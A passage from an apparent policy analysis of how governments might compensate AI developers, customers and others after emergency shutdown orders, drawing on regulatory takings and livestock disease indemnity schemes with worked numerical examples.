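The argument for zero payment also depends on officials making good decisions. Blume and colleagues concluded that additional compensation may be necessary if officials suffer from "fiscal illusion", meaning they count a cost only when it appears in their budget. The 4 per cent threshold is an example.

Making officials pay every cost would not necessarily correct their judgment, because they may also undervalue the benefits, as Kaplow points out. Suppose officials ignore half of the $500 million of harm because it would fall on organisations abroad. If they had to pay the full $110 million, they would not act until the chance of harm reached 44 per cent, twice the right level.

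Paying owners nothing also gives them a reason to make their property too valuable to take. In Miceli and Segerson's model, an underpaid owner invests too much because a careful government is less likely to take valuable property. A developer could similarly get hospitals and banks to depend on its model. If customer losses in the invented case were $200 million instead of $60 million, officials who counted every cost would wait until the chance of harm reached 50 per cent before acting. This is probably the most worrying effect of zero payment for AI, because the company would earn money from the dependence even if the government never considered a shutdown.

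Other owners hide the problem or act before the state can. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, give the example of a landowner who cuts down a forest early to keep officials from protecting it as endangered species habitat. An AI developer might similarly keep quiet about an intrusion or rush out a release before a new restriction takes effect.

### Paying only for mistaken or excessive action

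Miceli and Segerson propose a threshold rule under which the state pays full compensation if taking the property does more harm than good, and nothing otherwise. In the invented case, a stop at a 10 per cent chance of harm would cost the state $110 million, including $90 million in compensation to the developer and its customers. Since the expected benefit is only $50 million, even an agency that cared only about its budget would hold back. At 30 per cent, it would owe no compensation and would act. The rule works mainly through the threat of payment, so a state that followed it would rarely have to pay. The economist Donald Wittman similarly argued that paying only for bad decisions keeps administrative costs low, because governments should make fewer bad decisions than good ones.

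The state could instead pay whenever the danger turned out not to exist, even if officials had good reason to believe in it. It would always bear its $20 million of response costs, and would owe another $90 million if it was wrong. It would therefore act if:

500*p* > 20 + 90 × (1 − *p*)

This is true above about 19 per cent. That figure is slightly too low because the state doesn't count other people's losses when it turns out to be right. But this rule would be easier for a court to apply, since the court would only have to decide what the agents would have done, not what officials should have believed. It would also compensate people who lost money to an honest mistake, who get nothing under the threshold rule.

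What counts as excessive can change without any change in the law. Miceli and Segerson use this idea to explain two Supreme Court cases about Pennsylvania laws that made companies leave coal in the ground to support the land above. The Court required payment in 1922 but not in 1987, when surface land was more valuable and coal had more substitutes. Similarly, an order to stop the only model that hospitals can use might be excessive at first but reasonable after the hospitals have tested an alternative.

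The economist Benjamin Hermalin's "buy-back" rule would let the owner keep the property by paying the government what the taking was worth to the public. In the hypothetical case, with a 10 per cent chance of harm, the developer would have to pay $50 million to keep running. Stopping would cost it only $30 million, so it would stop unless customers contributed some of the $60 million they would lose in a shutdown. Thousands of customers could hardly negotiate such a contribution during an attack.

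### Paying less for late reports

Compensation for slaughtered livestock has to encourage farmers both to prevent disease and to report it. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, argue that a single payment can't do both well. If the state covers every loss, a farmer with infected animals ends up better off than one who spent money on prevention. They recommend partial payment to encourage prevention and a separate fine for failing to report.

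Paying too little can also discourage reporting. *Partitioning, a Novel Approach to Mitigate the Risk and Impact* reports that farmers commonly underreport African swine fever where compensation is insufficient. Reporting early brings immediate costs and doesn't reduce the farm's eventual losses, so some farmers sell apparently healthy pigs instead of reporting.

An AI developer faces a similar choice. Suppose officials have a 40 per cent chance of discovering an intrusion that it hides. Reporting leads to a shutdown that costs $30 million, while hiding costs an average of $12 million, so the developer hides it. If it gets no compensation, only a fine of at least $45 million would change its mind:

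0.4 × ($30 million + $45 million) = $30 million

If the state pays half the shutdown losses of a company that reports on time, reporting costs only $15 million, and a fine of $7.5 million is enough:

0.4 × ($30 million + $7.5 million) = $15 million

The Kill Switch draft sets a maximum fine of $2 million a day for violations other than defying an order. At that rate, the larger fine would take 23 days to build up and the smaller one four. This calculation leaves out the developer's liability to victims, which could make hiding more or less attractive depending on how much harm the developer expected.

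England already reduces compensation when farmers test their cattle late. The UK government's *The Cattle Compensation (England) Order 2019* (2019) sets compensation for an animal slaughtered after a tuberculosis test at full value if the test was up to 60 days overdue, 75 per cent up to 90 days, 50 per cent up to 180 days and 5 per cent after that. Farmers get written reasons for a reduction and can ask for a review. In its 2012 assessment of an earlier version, the UK government assumed that reduced payments would cut the number of overdue tests by 20 per cent. A similar scale for AI emergencies would have to measure delay in hours.

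The state should pay the same share of a company's losses for a prompt voluntary stop as for an ordered one. Otherwise, the company can save money by waiting for the order. If the state covers half of its losses, a company whose liability is capped at $100 million would stop the service when the chance of harm reaches 15 per cent instead of 30 per cent. The right level is 18 per cent. A company liable for all the harm would stop at 3 per cent, well below that level, so partial payment for voluntary stops makes much more sense where liability is limited.

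A company might also exaggerate its losses. *Not Just Compensation* proposes using an owner's own valuation both to set compensation and to judge whether the owner overdeveloped the property, in which case the owner gets nothing. A developer that overstated its model's value to increase a future claim would therefore risk losing the whole claim.

### A separate fund for customers

Customers receive no compensation under any of the six models on the assumptions used here, although they usually have the least control over the danger. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries when Anthropic's models went offline in June. A separate fund could pay customers without making the developer reluctant to stop its service.

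But full payment would discourage customers from preparing. The hospital in the earlier example had a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing $2 million, so a fallback system saved it an average of $100,000 a year. If the fund covered 80 per cent of the loss, the fallback would save the hospital only $20,000 a year, and it would have even less reason to buy one. The fund should therefore pay only customers that have tested a fallback, at least where a suitable one exists.

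Charging customers in advance would also help. Kaplow observes that a premium that reflects the risk preserves some of the incentive that free relief removes. Customers that depended heavily on one model would therefore pay more. If the fund covered 80 per cent of the $60 million in the invented case, and the chance of such a stop was 5 per cent a year, premiums would have to raise about $2.4 million a year before running costs.

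The fund would have to keep its rules stable and pay quickly, because a clinic that has to wait a year for its money may close first. *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* found that changing rules, heavy paperwork and long delays undermined Vietnam's compensation scheme for pig farmers.

### Combining the rules

The next table, again in millions of dollars, combines these rules with strict liability for the developer. The developer pays for the harm. Unless the stop was excessive, the developer also pays for the response, the state covers half of the shutdown losses after a prompt report, and the fund covers 80 per cent of customer losses. If the stop was excessive, the state pays for the response and all the losses from stopping.

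| Situation | Developer | State | Customers | Fund | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, prompt report | 75 | 15 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Real danger, late report | 90 | 0 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Excessive stop | 40 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This arrangement gives the developer a reason to report and makes the state pay for an unjustified order. Customers bear a small share of the loss when the stop was justified. If the stop was excessive, the developer still pays for the harm the intrusions caused, because the officials' mistake does not excuse them.

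Its main weakness is that the line between a justified stop and an excessive one depends on estimates that nobody can make precisely. If a judge thought the agents could have done $300 million of damage instead of $500 million, the threshold would rise from 22 to 37 per cent, and a stop ordered at a 30 per cent risk would cost the state $110 million. Officials could reduce that uncertainty by recording, when they issue the order, how much harm they expect, how likely they think it is and which narrower measures they considered. A court could then judge the estimate they made at the time instead of one their lawyers put together afterwards.
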